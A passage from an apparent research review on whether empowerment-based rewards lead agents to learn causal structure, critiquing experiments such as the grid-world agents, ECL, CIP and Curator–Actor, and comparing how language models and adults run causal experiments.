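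Salge and colleagues point out that when an agent's model of a state is very uncertain, the uncertainty acts like noise and lowers the empowerment the agent calculates. They ask how the agent could distinguish a truly random state from one it doesn't know well yet. The formula treats the two alike, although the agent could reduce the second kind of uncertainty by learning more. Much of the early work avoided the question by giving the agent an accurate model. In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues had an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, make regular head movements, then built the model from the recorded data. The researchers chose these movements, so the robot's exploration was not driven by maximising control.

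Salge and colleagues also suggest that an agent maximising its own estimate might explore if it could foresee how exploring would improve its model. This would help only in some cases. An agent in the familiar corner that expected to learn everything about the next room would still go there only if it thought the room might be worth more than 1.58 bits.

The score of 0 comes from the uniform prior, and other ways of handling ignorance give different scores. Counting frequencies, as in the direct calculation for language models, gives no value for an untried action because it divides zero by zero. After a few tries, it tends to give too high a value. Salge and colleagues warn of the same problem when continuous measurements are sorted into too many bins. Each action then appears to have its own distinct result, and empowerment reaches its maximum everywhere. An agent with this error might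 wander into new places, but it would do so because it overestimated its control there.

A decoder network may reduce the problem by generalising. If a new room looks like the old ones, the network may correctly predict what the agent's actions did there, and the estimate will be about right on the first visit. Generalising fails in places that work differently, which are also where the agent has most to learn.

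*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) states that an agent can increase its empowerment only by moving to more empowered states. This is correct for true empowerment in a world with fixed dynamics, but an agent's estimate of its empowerment can also rise because the agent learns. Yiu and colleagues object to this view when they emphasise empowerment gain. A standard empowerment reward is based on the estimate at the agent's current state, so the agent gets no reward for improving the estimate until it has risen.

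### An agent among ice and lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested what this does to an agent that builds its own model. Their world was a grid with walls, lava that killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice on which it slipped unpredictably. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. It started in the upper right corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to get out. Beyond the gap, it could reach a larger open area at the bottom right by a short cut across the ice or by a longer route without ice.

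They compared novelty, information gain and empowerment as rewards. They calculated empowerment one step ahead by applying the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to the agent's own model. Two further rewards combined information gain and empowerment, one by adding them and the other by multiplying them.

The first agent was "tabular", meaning that it kept a table of how often each action in each state had led to every other state. A state consisted of the agent's position and the direction it faced. For each reward, the agent ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps.

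With empowerment alone, the agent stayed in its starting state and never died. With information gain alone, it discovered more of the grid than any other version, but it often risked death by going onto the ice to learn how it would slip, and slid into the lava. With the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it recognised them, which gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

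Information gain has a practical weakness on the ice. The agent needs many slips to estimate the odds of slipping each way, but only one step to learn what an ordinary square does, so information gain keeps rewarding it on the ice for much longer. In theory the reward should disappear once the agent has learned the odds, just as it should in front of the noisy television. Empowerment gives the agent a reason to leave before then, because slipping reduces its control regardless of how well it knows the odds.

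The agent that stayed at home seems to confirm the argument about unexplored places. Its table did begin with a uniform prior, so a state where it had tried nothing scored 0 bits. But Mantiuk and colleagues made the table update very quickly, and by their formula a single try makes the agent about 99% sure of what an action does. In a large grid, this gives the following estimates for a state where the three actions really have three distinct results:

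| Actions tried in that state | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| One | 0.96 bits |
| Two | 1.53 bits |
| All three | 1.57 bits |

The estimate is nearly complete after the agent has tried two actions. An untried action could lead anywhere, and that range of possible results is easy to tell apart from the two known results. So a reward for empowerment gives this agent almost no reason to find out what its third action does.

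The agent may also have stayed in the corner for a simpler reason. With three actions, one-step empowerment can't exceed 1.58 bits, and an agent on an ordinary square already has that much because each action has a different result. Turning left and turning right leave it facing different ways, and moving forward takes it to the next square or, if there is a wall, leaves it as it was. Even an agent with a perfect map would therefore gain no one-step empowerment by leaving the corner. Salge and colleagues make the same point about a maze, where an agent shut in a tiny room has as much one-step empowerment as one in an open field.

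The experiment can't separate these explanations, because either would keep the agent in the corner. A longer horizon could help, because over five or ten steps the agent could reach more positions from the open area at the bottom right than from the corner. An agent that knew the map would go there. If an agent that had to learn the map stayed in the corner, the reason would be that it hadn't learned the map well enough. The horizon can't be too long, though. Salge and colleagues note that an agent looking 100 steps ahead in the 10-by-10 maze could reach every square from every other, so all positions would be equally good and it would again have no reason to move.

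### An agent that learns from pictures

Mantiuk and colleagues' second agent used DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model from pixels. It compresses the images into internal states and learns to predict how its actions change them. Finding the best mix of actions would have taken too much computation, so the researchers measured empowerment with every action equally likely. The agent ran for a million steps in the same grid.

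With empowerment alone, this agent explored the whole corner room but never got through the gap, as agents with the other rewards did. Adding empowerment to information gain helped again, though less than it had with the tabular agent. The internal states change as the model learns, so the estimate for a familiar place may change too, which could be one reason this agent moved about more.

Mantiuk and colleagues then asked whether what the agent had learned would help it elsewhere. They built four simpler kinds of grid, each either deterministic or random and either harmless or harmful. The random grids had walls or blue balls whose positions changed unpredictably, and the harmful ones contained lava or balls that made the agent lose points. The agent first trained in each kind with only its intrinsic reward. They then tested it in new grids of a similar kind, with a different layout or different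 dynamics, where it could earn only an external reward, such as for reaching a goal.

Agents trained on novelty or information gain did best in the deterministic grids, while agents trained on empowerment did better in the random ones. Agents trained on combined rewards generally did at least as well as those trained on either reward alone.

The agents' behaviour during training helps to explain this. In deterministic grids, the empowerment agent settled into what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", far from walls and lava or close to where it started. Avoiding obstacles preserved its options but meant it saw little of the grid. In random grids no position stayed comfortable for long, so it kept moving to maintain its influence. In the harmless random grids, the information-gain agent saw a great variety of things but seldom reached the goal, because it stayed near the start and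 watched the walls move. The novelty agent had the least varied experience, because its internal states always differed slightly from one moment to the next and it was rewarded for these differences without going anywhere new.

An agent that seeks only control may therefore explore if the world keeps disturbing it. This qualifies the argument about unexplored places but makes exploration depend on the environment. A child in a quiet nursery with every toy in reach would be in the same position as the agent in the deterministic grid, yet such settings are where developmental psychologists usually find children experimenting.

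The tests in new grids also measure causal knowledge rather indirectly. An agent might do well because it had learned how moving balls behave, or only because it had learned to recognise balls. Richens and Everitt's theorem, in the version for agents that act on their environment, would imply that an agent had a causal model if it got the best possible score under every change that anyone could make to the grid. A better average score than its rivals in a handful of new layouts implies much less. DreamerV3 also learns to predict from its experience whatever reward it receives. Seeking control can influence which experiences it has, but the ability to learn from them was part of its design.

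### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A related family of methods rewards an agent for learning a set of distinguishable skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced the best-known example, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random skill number, say from 1 to 10, and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. A network predicts the number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets more reward when the network assigns a higher probability to the correct number, so the agent learns to behave recognisably differently for each one. A further reward for varied actions keeps each skill from becoming too rigid. Simulated bodies trained with only these rewards learned to run and jump.

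The calculation is Mohamed and Rezende's bound with the skill number in place of the action sequence. If the network always recognises which of ten skills the agent used, the bound is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Three differences from standard empowerment matter for Gopnik's argument. A skill can respond to what the agent sees along the way, so it can include small experiments like flipping the switch and checking the lamp. The agent also has to carry out its skills to earn the reward, so it can't just move to a place with many options and stop there. After training, it can look up which skill leads to which kind of result, which gives it some achievable control. If an agent wanted a dim light but had the dimmer's scale backwards, maximal empowerment wouldn't help it, whereas an agent with four skills for the dimmer could pick the one that had produced a dim light before.

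However, skills can be recognisable without being interesting. A robot could earn the full 3.3 bits by standing in ten different places, without touching the objects in the room. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved more generally that maximising the mutual information between skills and states does not give the agent the best policy for every possible reward. They also found that, under certain assumptions about how the agent adapts later, the average of its skills is the best starting point when an opponent chooses the most difficult reward possible.

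That result is about preparedness, which empowerment was designed to measure, and not about causes. In the room where the agent has both the wall switch and the battery, it can learn four skills if the switch and the lamp control separate things, and two if the fan always follows the lamp. Somebody who compared the two cases could infer something about the wiring from the number of skills, but an agent that finds only two has no need to represent why it couldn't find a third.

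### Whether anyone has tested for causal knowledge

The experiments so far measured where agents went, how often they died and what rewards they earned. None tested whether an agent could predict what would happen if somebody else intervened. In their 2024 proposal *Empowerment and Causal Learning*, Dahmani, Lidayan and Gopnik hypothesised that empowerment could connect reinforcement learning in agents with causal learning in people.

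Nobody seems to have published a direct test of that hypothesis on agents whose only reward is empowerment. Dai and Gopnik measured causal knowledge directly, but in adults who had been told to find a rule. Yiu and colleagues also studied people, both children and adults. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained agents in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, but built in a component that learns a causal graph.

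The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Dai and colleagues, in which ordinary empowerment helped agents recover causal graphs only when they used it to choose interventions and used representational empowerment to choose how finely to observe. These agents already had a method for inferring graphs, so the results show only how well empowerment guides such agents' choice of experiments.

Dai and colleagues also gave a version of the task to 70 people, who had to discover how flasks with different temperatures, colours and weights affected one another. At each step, people chose a coarse, medium or fine measurement, where finer measurements were noisier, and then picked a property to change. Ordinary empowerment was the best predictor of which property they changed, but not of how finely they measured. People chose the medium setting 43% of the time and moved towards it over successive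 tasks, as representational empowerment (control over one's own concepts) would predict. Those who used the medium setting more also achieved more of their goals later, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.24). As with the simulated agents that did best, seeking control over the world was a reasonable guide to what to try next, but something else determined what people paid attention to.

Experimenters could test agents directly in the rooms with the switch, the lamp and the fan. An agent would move freely between two rooms, one where the lamp's light drives the fan and one where the switch powers the lamp and fan separately, with a switch and a battery to use in each. The first room offers only 1 bit of control and the second offers 2, so an agent that seeks control has a reason to learn which is which. After training, the experimenters would light the lamp themselves with the switch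 off and check whether the agent's model predicts what the fan will do. They would compare it with an agent that had the same learning method but had acted at random for just as long. Then they would repeat the test with a handle in each room that lets the agent turn the fan directly. Both rooms would now offer 2 bits, so the reward would no longer favour either. If seeking control drives an agent to learn causes, the control-seeking agent should predict the fan better than the random one in the first version, and this advantage should shrink or vanish in the second.

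## Simulated agents that also build a model of causes

Several research groups have combined a reward for control with a separate component that learns causal structure. Such an agent may learn an accurate causal graph, but this supports Gopnik's second conclusion, that control brings causal knowledge, only if seeking control helped the agent learn the graph. That component might have done just as well on data gathered for some other reason.

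### Control over one object at a time

The simplest combination measures control separately for each object. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated robot arms. An arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it, so its actions affect the object in some situations and not in others. For object j in situation s, they calculate

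C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s),

which is the information that the robot's action carries into the object's next state when the robot picks its actions uniformly at random. This can't exceed the robot's one-step empowerment, because it covers only one object and doesn't search for the best mix of actions.

Seitzer and colleagues prove that this quantity is positive exactly when the causal graph for that situation has an arrow from the action to the object, so here the same calculation measures control and detects a cause. To estimate it, they train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the situation and the action, then give it a sample of different actions. If the predictions are all alike, the robot has no influence over the object at that moment.

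In a task where the arm picks up an object and puts it elsewhere, this method had an average precision of 0.96. (A score of 1 would mean it ranked every situation with influence above every situation without it.) A detector based on physical contact scored 0.77. It would miss moments when the arm isn't touching the object but could reach it with its next movement. When the researchers rewarded a robot for getting into situations where it had influence, it quickly discovered useful behaviour without any task reward.

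Someone must divide the world into objects before the method can be used, and it finds only the causal arrows that start from the agent's own action. In the room with the wall switch, the lamp and the fan, the switch carries 1 bit to each device once both have settled, whether or not the lamp's light drives the fan.

### A mask for the whole graph

Cao and colleagues try to recover the arrows between objects as well. Their system, ECL (Empowerment through Causal Learning), works in three stages.

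In the first stage, the agent gathers experience and trains a neural network to predict every variable's next value from all the current variables and the action. This network is called the dense model because any input can affect any prediction. A structure learner then produces a causal mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which a 1 means that a variable or the action directly affects another variable. The masked model predicts each variable's next value using only the inputs marked with a 1 for that variable.

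ECL can use either of two existing structure learners. One leaves out each input in turn and checks whether the predictions get worse. The other penalises every arrow in the mask, so training removes arrows that barely improve the predictions.

Both rely on strong assumptions, including that the agent observes every relevant variable and that no variable affects another within the same time step. Suppose each effect in the lamp and fan room takes exactly one step. If the lamp's light drives the fan, the fan starts one step after the lamp, whereas if the switch powers them separately, they start together. An agent that flipped the switch at random could tell the two rooms apart by prediction alone. But a fan with its own slow connection to the switch would violate the one-step assumption and mislead the agent.

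In the second stage, the agent learns an exploration policy that seeks states where its empowerment under the masked model most exceeds its empowerment under the dense model. The mask is meant to remove irrelevant variables and so direct the agent towards things it can actually control. The agent explores, uses the new data to revise the mask, and explores again with a reward based on the revised mask. The dense model stays fixed throughout.

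Cao and colleagues rewrite this gap as a difference between two entropies plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. They then drop the entropies "for simplicity", so the reward that ECL optimises is the divergence alone rather than the full gap.

The change matters when the dense model has picked up a chance pattern. Suppose a coin toss turns a lamp on or off at every step and the switch does nothing. The mask correctly has no arrow from the switch to the lamp, but the dense model gives the lamp a 70% chance of lighting after "up" and a 30% chance after "down".

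| | Useless switch, dense model wrong | Working switch, both models right |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, masked model | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, dense model | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |
| Gap (the stated objective) | −0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| Divergence (the reward used) | +0.13 bits | 0 bits |

The stated objective would steer the agent away from the useless switch, but the reward actually used steers the agent towards it. This mismatch arises because the derivation confuses a difference in how uncertain two models are with a difference in what they predict. The dropped entropies don't cause it, since they cancel out in this example.

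ECL's exploration therefore leads the agent to places where its two models disagree. This is a sensible way to test a mask, because new data from those places can show which model is right. But rewarding disagreement is closer to rewarding learning than to rewarding control. The policy that gathers data in the first stage also seeks disagreement between a dense and a causal predictor, an idea from an earlier system called CDL.

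### What the comparisons and ablations show

Cao and colleagues tested ECL in six environments. In the "chemical" environment, ten objects affect one another's colours, and the researchers arranged the causal arrows in three ways: a chain, a "collider" with several causes of one effect, and a dense "full" graph. A second environment has five objects of different weights on a small grid, where an object can push only lighter ones. In a third, a simulated robot arm had to reach for, pick up and stack objects. In the other three, the agent saw only pictures, with distractions such as a video playing in the background.

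The most useful comparisons keep the same structure learner and add ECL's other components. CDL uses the leave-one-out method, and a system called REG uses the penalty. The scores below are F1 scores, which Dai and colleagues also used to measure graph recovery.

| Chemical graph | CDL alone | ECL with CDL's method | REG alone | ECL with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
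| Collider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Full | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The structure learners recovered most of each graph without ECL. ECL helped most on the full graph, where REG missed 21% of the true arrows and ECL missed 10%. A third causal method, GRADER, scored 0.98 on that graph, slightly better than either version of ECL.

Even the improvement may not come from how ECL explores, because the second stage also gives the structure learner more data and updates. In the full graph, ECL's predictions were about as accurate as CDL's after 500,000 training steps, the number used for CDL, and were most accurate after 600,000. A fairer test would keep the second stage but have the agent explore at random for the same number of steps, then compare the graphs.

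None of the ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one component at a time, does this. They all measured task reward or success. Learning the causal model and the task together lowered the reward and made training less stable. In three image-based control tasks, agents performed better with the gap reward than with empowerment under the masked model alone.

The most revealing ablation removes a curiosity reward that ECL adds in its third stage, when the agent uses its learned models to plan how to carry out a task. The agent earns this reward for reaching situations that the masked model predicts worse than the dense model does. With the reward, ECL using CDL's method outperformed all its rivals in the chemical environment, the grid and the robot arm tasks. Without it, ECL performed only about as well as CDL in the chemical environment. The advantage there therefore seems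 to come mostly from curiosity during the task, rather than from the earlier search for control or a better graph.

In ECL, the built-in structure learner finds the causal links. Exploration may give it better data, but the experiments don't measure this effect separately, and the agent isn't really exploring to maximise its control.

### Causes of reward

A second system from the same group, CIP, uses causal knowledge to direct the search for control (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). It first applies DirectLiNGAM, a standard causal discovery method, to find which parts of the state and which components of an action affect the agent's task reward. In a robot football task, for example, the ball's position matters but some other details don't. CIP then swaps the irrelevant details between recorded experiences to create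 extra training data.

CIP then gives the agent a bonus for empowerment, weighted towards the components of its actions that affect the reward. The bonus is higher when the agent acts in varied ways and a network can infer each action from the states before and after it, as in Mohamed and Rezende's method.

Removing the bonus lowered the average score in all eight simulated walking, running and reaching tasks. The score fell 13% for a running "half-cheetah" and 16% for a one-legged robot that had to stand, but less than 3% in five other tasks. It fell 20% in the remaining task, but scores there varied so much between runs that this means little. In a separate task, a robot hand with 28 controllable joints learned to open a door almost every time using this method, while the three rival methods made no significant progress.

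These results bear on whether causal knowledge makes seeking control more useful. This is closer to Gopnik's first conclusion than to her second, but the evidence is indirect even for the first. This ablation removes the whole empowerment bonus, so we can't tell from it whether the causal weights improve on an unweighted bonus. The graph that CIP learns has arrows into the reward but none between the objects, so it wouldn't help predict what happens when somebody else moves the ball.

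### Control over one's own models

ECL and CIP choose arrows between variables that somebody has already defined. Dai and colleagues start with the earlier choice of which variables and distinctions a model should contain. They separate the process that generates what happens in the world, the model a learner builds for its current task, and the library of concepts the learner carries from one task to the next.

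They call ordinary empowerment environmental, to distinguish it from representational empowerment, or control over one's own concepts. If Z is the learner's current model and library, and U is a sequence of T edits to them, then

R(z) = max over p(U) of I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z).

Suppose an agent wants to be able to produce four levels of brightness but doesn't know what the dial does. It can leave its model unchanged, add the fact that the dial controls the brightness, or add the dial's serial number. These three options lead to three different models, so its representational empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But only learning what the dial controls changes which goals the agent can achieve. If the output of the channel is the list of achievable goals, there are only two possible outputs, and the figure drops to 1 bit. Dai and colleagues call this the grounded version.

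Grounding removes useless distinctions but doesn't favour good edits over bad ones. An agent that already understands the dial and could delete that knowledge also gets 1 bit, because the deletion would change which goals it can achieve. The capacity measures how much the agent can alter its own abilities, for better or worse. To improve, a learner needs a further rule that favours gaining abilities, and Dai and colleagues use one in the last of their three experiments.

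### How much detail people choose

In the first experiment, the flask task, people chose how finely to measure underlying values that ran from 1 to 16. The fine setting divided the values into eight levels, the medium into four and the coarse into two. Each person worked through four sets of flasks, with up to 20 steps of exploration per set, then drew a causal graph and tried to achieve two goals, such as bringing a flask's weight to a certain level.

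People chose the medium setting most often, the fine setting on 38% of steps and the coarse setting on 19%. Avoiding effort doesn't fully explain these choices, because people took 7.3 to 7.6 seconds on average whichever setting they chose, and used the coarse setting less in later tasks. Those who used the fine setting more achieved fewer of their goals (r = −0.29).

Of the criteria that Dai and colleagues compared, representational empowerment best predicted which level of detail people chose, and environmental empowerment best predicted which property they chose, but neither result is secure. Habits and general preferences explained most of what could be predicted about the level of detail, since people repeated their previous setting on 67% of steps. Including these in the statistical model improved its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the data, by 928 units over random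 guessing. Adding representational empowerment improved it by only about 12 more. The researchers also had to reconstruct each person's beliefs to calculate representational empowerment, and the median improvement across twelve ways of doing so was close to zero. They call the evidence on environmental empowerment inconclusive too.

The calculation also departs from the definition. In this experiment, the channel's input is a change to a flask rather than an edit to a model. Its output is the set of goals that the person's current model predicts the change would achieve. A good fit would therefore show that people care about control over outcomes relevant to their goals and ignore finer distinctions, but not that they seek control over their own concepts.

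### When the best model for goals isn't the best graph

In the second experiment, the best simulated learners used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail and environmental empowerment to choose interventions. When they chose interventions by information gain instead, their score for recovering the graph on new tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.60. This is some evidence that seeking control is a good way to choose the next experiment.

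This result is weaker than it looks, because learners that always used the medium setting and intervened at random scored 0.71 in a separate check with the same amount of noise. Choosing interventions for control may only have made up for the times when the other learners picked the wrong level of detail.

An adaptive criterion should be more useful when nobody knows the best setting in advance, so Dai and colleagues varied which level of detail was most reliable.

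| Setting that best recovers the graph | Most common choice, representational empowerment | Most common choice, environmental empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium (63%) | Fine (97%) |
| Fine | Fine (97%) | Fine (97%) |
| Coarse | Fine (91%) | Fine (97%) |

Representational empowerment adapted in the first two cases but failed in the third. There its learners scored only 0.14 on recovering the graph, while learners that always used the coarse setting scored 0.52. Dai and colleagues explain that the criterion rewards the ability to bring about particular outcomes, and eight levels allow more precise outcomes than two. With 1,000 interventions, a learner can also average out much of the noise. Choosing eight levels may suit the learner's goals, even though it makes the graph much less accurate.

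### Concepts proposed by a language model

In the third experiment, a language model generated new concepts instead of choosing from a fixed set of options, as the learner had in the first two. It used observations of an agent in a simple grid world to propose symbols for a planning program. These included predicates, such as "holding" or "locked", and operators, which describe what an action requires and changes.

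The system, called Curator–Actor, tests each proposal in four steps:

1. The Curator, which contains the language model, proposes a concept and some goals that the concept might make achievable, along with goals the agent could already achieve.
2. A planning program uses the expanded model to make a plan for each goal.
3. The Actor carries out the plans and reports which ones worked.
4. The Curator keeps the concept if it is reliable and the increase in successful goals outweighs a fixed cost for storing it.

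The last step adds the missing preference for gaining abilities. The score is essentially the gain in achievable control minus a penalty for the concept. Dai and colleagues say it is a practical rule, not an estimate of channel capacity.

They trained the system on four levels of BabyAI, where an agent fetches objects and unlocks doors, and on three levels of a game based on Zelda. They then froze the library and tested it on the earlier levels and on new ones. The ablation, called the Hoarder, used the same proposals and reliability checks but stored every reliable concept. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned actions directly, without symbols.

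| Success rate | BabyAI, earlier levels | BabyAI, new levels | Zelda, earlier levels | Zelda, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61% | 47% | 51% | 48% |
| Hoarder | 24% | 3% | 12% | 6% |
| PPO | 33% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

WorldCoder, which has a language model write a program that simulates the world, was a stronger baseline. The full system beat it by 15 to 30 percentage points on three of the four new BabyAI levels and by 8 to 12 on the new Zelda levels. In BabyAI, the full system's library was less than half the size of WorldCoder's program. Motif, which rewards an agent according to a language model's preferences, did badly, but it was unlikely to do well because its language model had to judge behaviour without knowing the task. The reward learned from those judgements predicted them no better than chance.

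The Hoarder's collapse shows that the system needs to discard concepts, but not that representational empowerment is the best way to choose which ones to keep, because the researchers didn't try another selection method, such as keeping only the concepts the agent used most. They ran each condition only three times and describe the results as preliminary.

### Accurate enough for which goals

Gopnik's second conclusion is about gaining "a more accurate causal model", but the learners in these experiments have a different aim, which Dai and colleagues make precise in a theorem. Suppose every concept in a model carries a penalty, and all the penalties together are too small to outweigh the loss of one goal. The best-scoring model then achieves as many goals as any model could, with the smallest total penalty. It leaves out everything that makes no difference to those goals, including any causal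 arrow that doesn't lie on a path from something the agent can change to something it wants.

A learner of this kind can even prefer a false model to a true one. The cook whose two mistakes cancel out bakes good bread with one belief, that it needs 200 degrees. The true model requires two beliefs, that bread needs 220 degrees and that her oven is inaccurate. As long as her only goal is to bake bread in that oven, the false model works just as well and is simpler.

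In other cases the learner has no reason to prefer the true model. If it can use only the wall switch, it can achieve the same goals with a model in which the lamp's light drives the fan as with one in which the switch powers both. Each model has two arrows, so applying the same penalty for every arrow wouldn't favour either one.

Gopnik's conclusion therefore needs a qualification, because seeking control can make a model more accurate about the causal relations that affect the learner's goals while leaving it incomplete or wrong about everything else. More varied goals would help, since a cook who also has to use a friend's oven has a reason to learn about it. But the goals have to involve the relations the agent needs to learn. One of the new BabyAI levels required the agent to put one object next to a second, and a third next to a fourth, and every system succeeded less than 15% of the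 time. The language model could propose the concept "next to", but all the practice goals it set involved a single object or the agent itself. The concept didn't help with any of those goals, so the Curator had no basis for keeping it.

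## Learning causal structure without seeking control

A learner can learn causal structure without a drive for control. It needs data from interventions, which it can get from other people's experiments or by choosing its own based on what it expects to learn from them. Either way, it can learn about causes that don't affect its goals.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Suppose a lamp and a fan are each on half the time, and their states match on 90% of days. The lamp might drive the fan, the fan might drive the lamp, or a hidden timer might drive both. All three arrangements can produce these figures, so watching alone cannot distinguish them. But suppose a log also covers days when a visitor tossed a coin to decide whether to turn on the lamp. If the lamp drives the fan, their states will still match on 90% of those days. If it doesn't, they will match on only half. Anyone who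 reads the log learns as much as the visitor did, provided it records on which days the visitor set the lamp.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, has argued that a system that only optimises some property of its data can't learn more than associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that data a learner receives passively can still describe interventions. Scientific papers report experiments that their readers didn't carry out, and so does much of the text that language models learn from.

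One experiment trained an agent only by imitation. In each episode, the agent faced a new causal graph of five variables, A to E. It had five steps to set variables and see what changed, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It trained on recordings of an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and chose the best intervention. The agent got no reward during training and learned only to predict the expert's next action.

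In all the training recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, but in the test it was a major influence on E. The agent still earned close to the maximum possible reward, which required it to discover this effect from its own experiments. Its choices matched the best ones more often than they matched simple shortcuts, such as repeating whatever had given the goal variable its highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those, even in combinations that the expert had never tested.

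Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to experiment on objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which one earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of these features, and the correct answer in the test was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

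Agents can learn from explanations what correlations leave ambiguous. Some agents trained on scenes in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so they couldn't tell from the data which feature mattered. Those that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects.

These agents received no reward for control, so a learner can acquire a method of experimenting without one. But someone had to design the original experiments, and the agents still had to intervene for themselves in each new system. The expert also behaved almost perfectly, and the graphs were small and had no loops. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

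Choosing the experiments does help people. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, gave adults a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Either any nexiom switched the machine on, or all the nexioms had to be on it together. Some people chose their own tests, while others each watched the tests and results of one of these people. When all the nexioms were needed, 69% of those who chose identified them exactly, compared with 45% of those who watched, although both groups saw the same evidence.

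A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them identified the nexioms. So proposing tests isn't enough, and people also need to see the results of their own tests. This is a reason to let a learner choose its experiments, but not to make it value control, since these people were trying to find a rule.

### What language models can work out

Yiu and colleagues write that large language models have "very limited" capacities for causal inference and learning. In their example, a model might associate "fire" with "smoke" without having learned that fire causes smoke. The studies they cite for this claim are from 2021 to 2024.

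*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that language models get much of their causal knowledge from scientific text written by people who understood the causes, not from experiments. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that models do much worse on causal questions that postdate their training data. Because a model can answer familiar questions by recall, a fair test of whether it can discover causes must use a system that nobody has written about.

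Older tests of discovery also gave the models little information. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) described some machines in text and asked models whether a new machine worked like one of two earlier ones, without letting them experiment.

Samiei and colleagues let six language models choose their own tests on the nexiom machine. The all-together rule is harder because testing objects one at a time reveals little. If each of the four objects fails alone, any of the 11 combinations of two or more might still be the required set. The table shows how often each learner found both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

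| Learner | Any nexiom works | All needed together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |

GPT-5 outperformed the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded with the harder rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for adults. These results are hard to reconcile with the description "very limited", although Yiu and Gopnik co-wrote both papers.

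There are some reasons for caution. The other five models did worse than adults on the harder rule, and each model's 24 trials per rule covered only six arrangements of the objects. The machine also works like the blicket detector, which psychologists have written about since 2000. The models may therefore have recalled how to solve such puzzles, even though the machine had an invented name.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new causal system at random for every episode, which makes it much harder for a model to rely on recall. The model gets some measurements of crystals and can then change certain properties of one crystal to see what happens. It has to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations, and state which properties affect which.

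With measurements alone, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of six-variable systems, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, it got 80% of the predictions right and its graph score rose to 0.80. It can predict the frequency without the full graph because it needs only the equation for frequency, and not the links among the other properties. (Measurements alone may also leave some arrows undetermined, so the low score isn't necessarily all the model's fault.)

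Poor use of evidence limited GPT-5-mini more than the number of experiments it was allowed. It predicted the frequency correctly in 48% of four-variable systems. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted experiments unused, and the failed runs ended with theories that contradicted the model's own data. Making the model check its theory against those data before answering raised its success rate to 60%.

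Nobody seems to have repeated Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with a current language model, but Yang and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-5-mini. They gave it a record of well-chosen interventions and their results instead of letting it choose its own interventions. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that such records don't replace a model's own experiments. But if the interventions were as informative as intended, the result is evidence of how this model uses records rather than of a limit on how much can be learned from them.

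The description "very limited" is therefore out of date for the strongest models on small systems, but they still make more errors as systems grow. With seven variables, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 64%, and its graphs averaged 4.8 missing, extra or reversed arrows. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what language models can now do.

These newer results can't show that passive learning alone is enough, because developers often add reinforcement learning after a model has learned from text. That training rewards something like achievable control, since a model has to bring about the results a task requires, but it doesn't reward control for its own sake. The models' success is therefore still evidence that an empowerment reward isn't needed.

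### Experiments chosen for what they teach

A learner that chooses its own experiments can aim them directly at causes. In the theory of experimental design, the expected information gain of an experiment e is

G(e) = I(M; O | e) = H(M) − H(M | O, e),

where M is the unknown causal model and O is the result. So information gain depends on how much the outcome reveals about the causal model, whereas empowerment depends on how much it reveals about the action.

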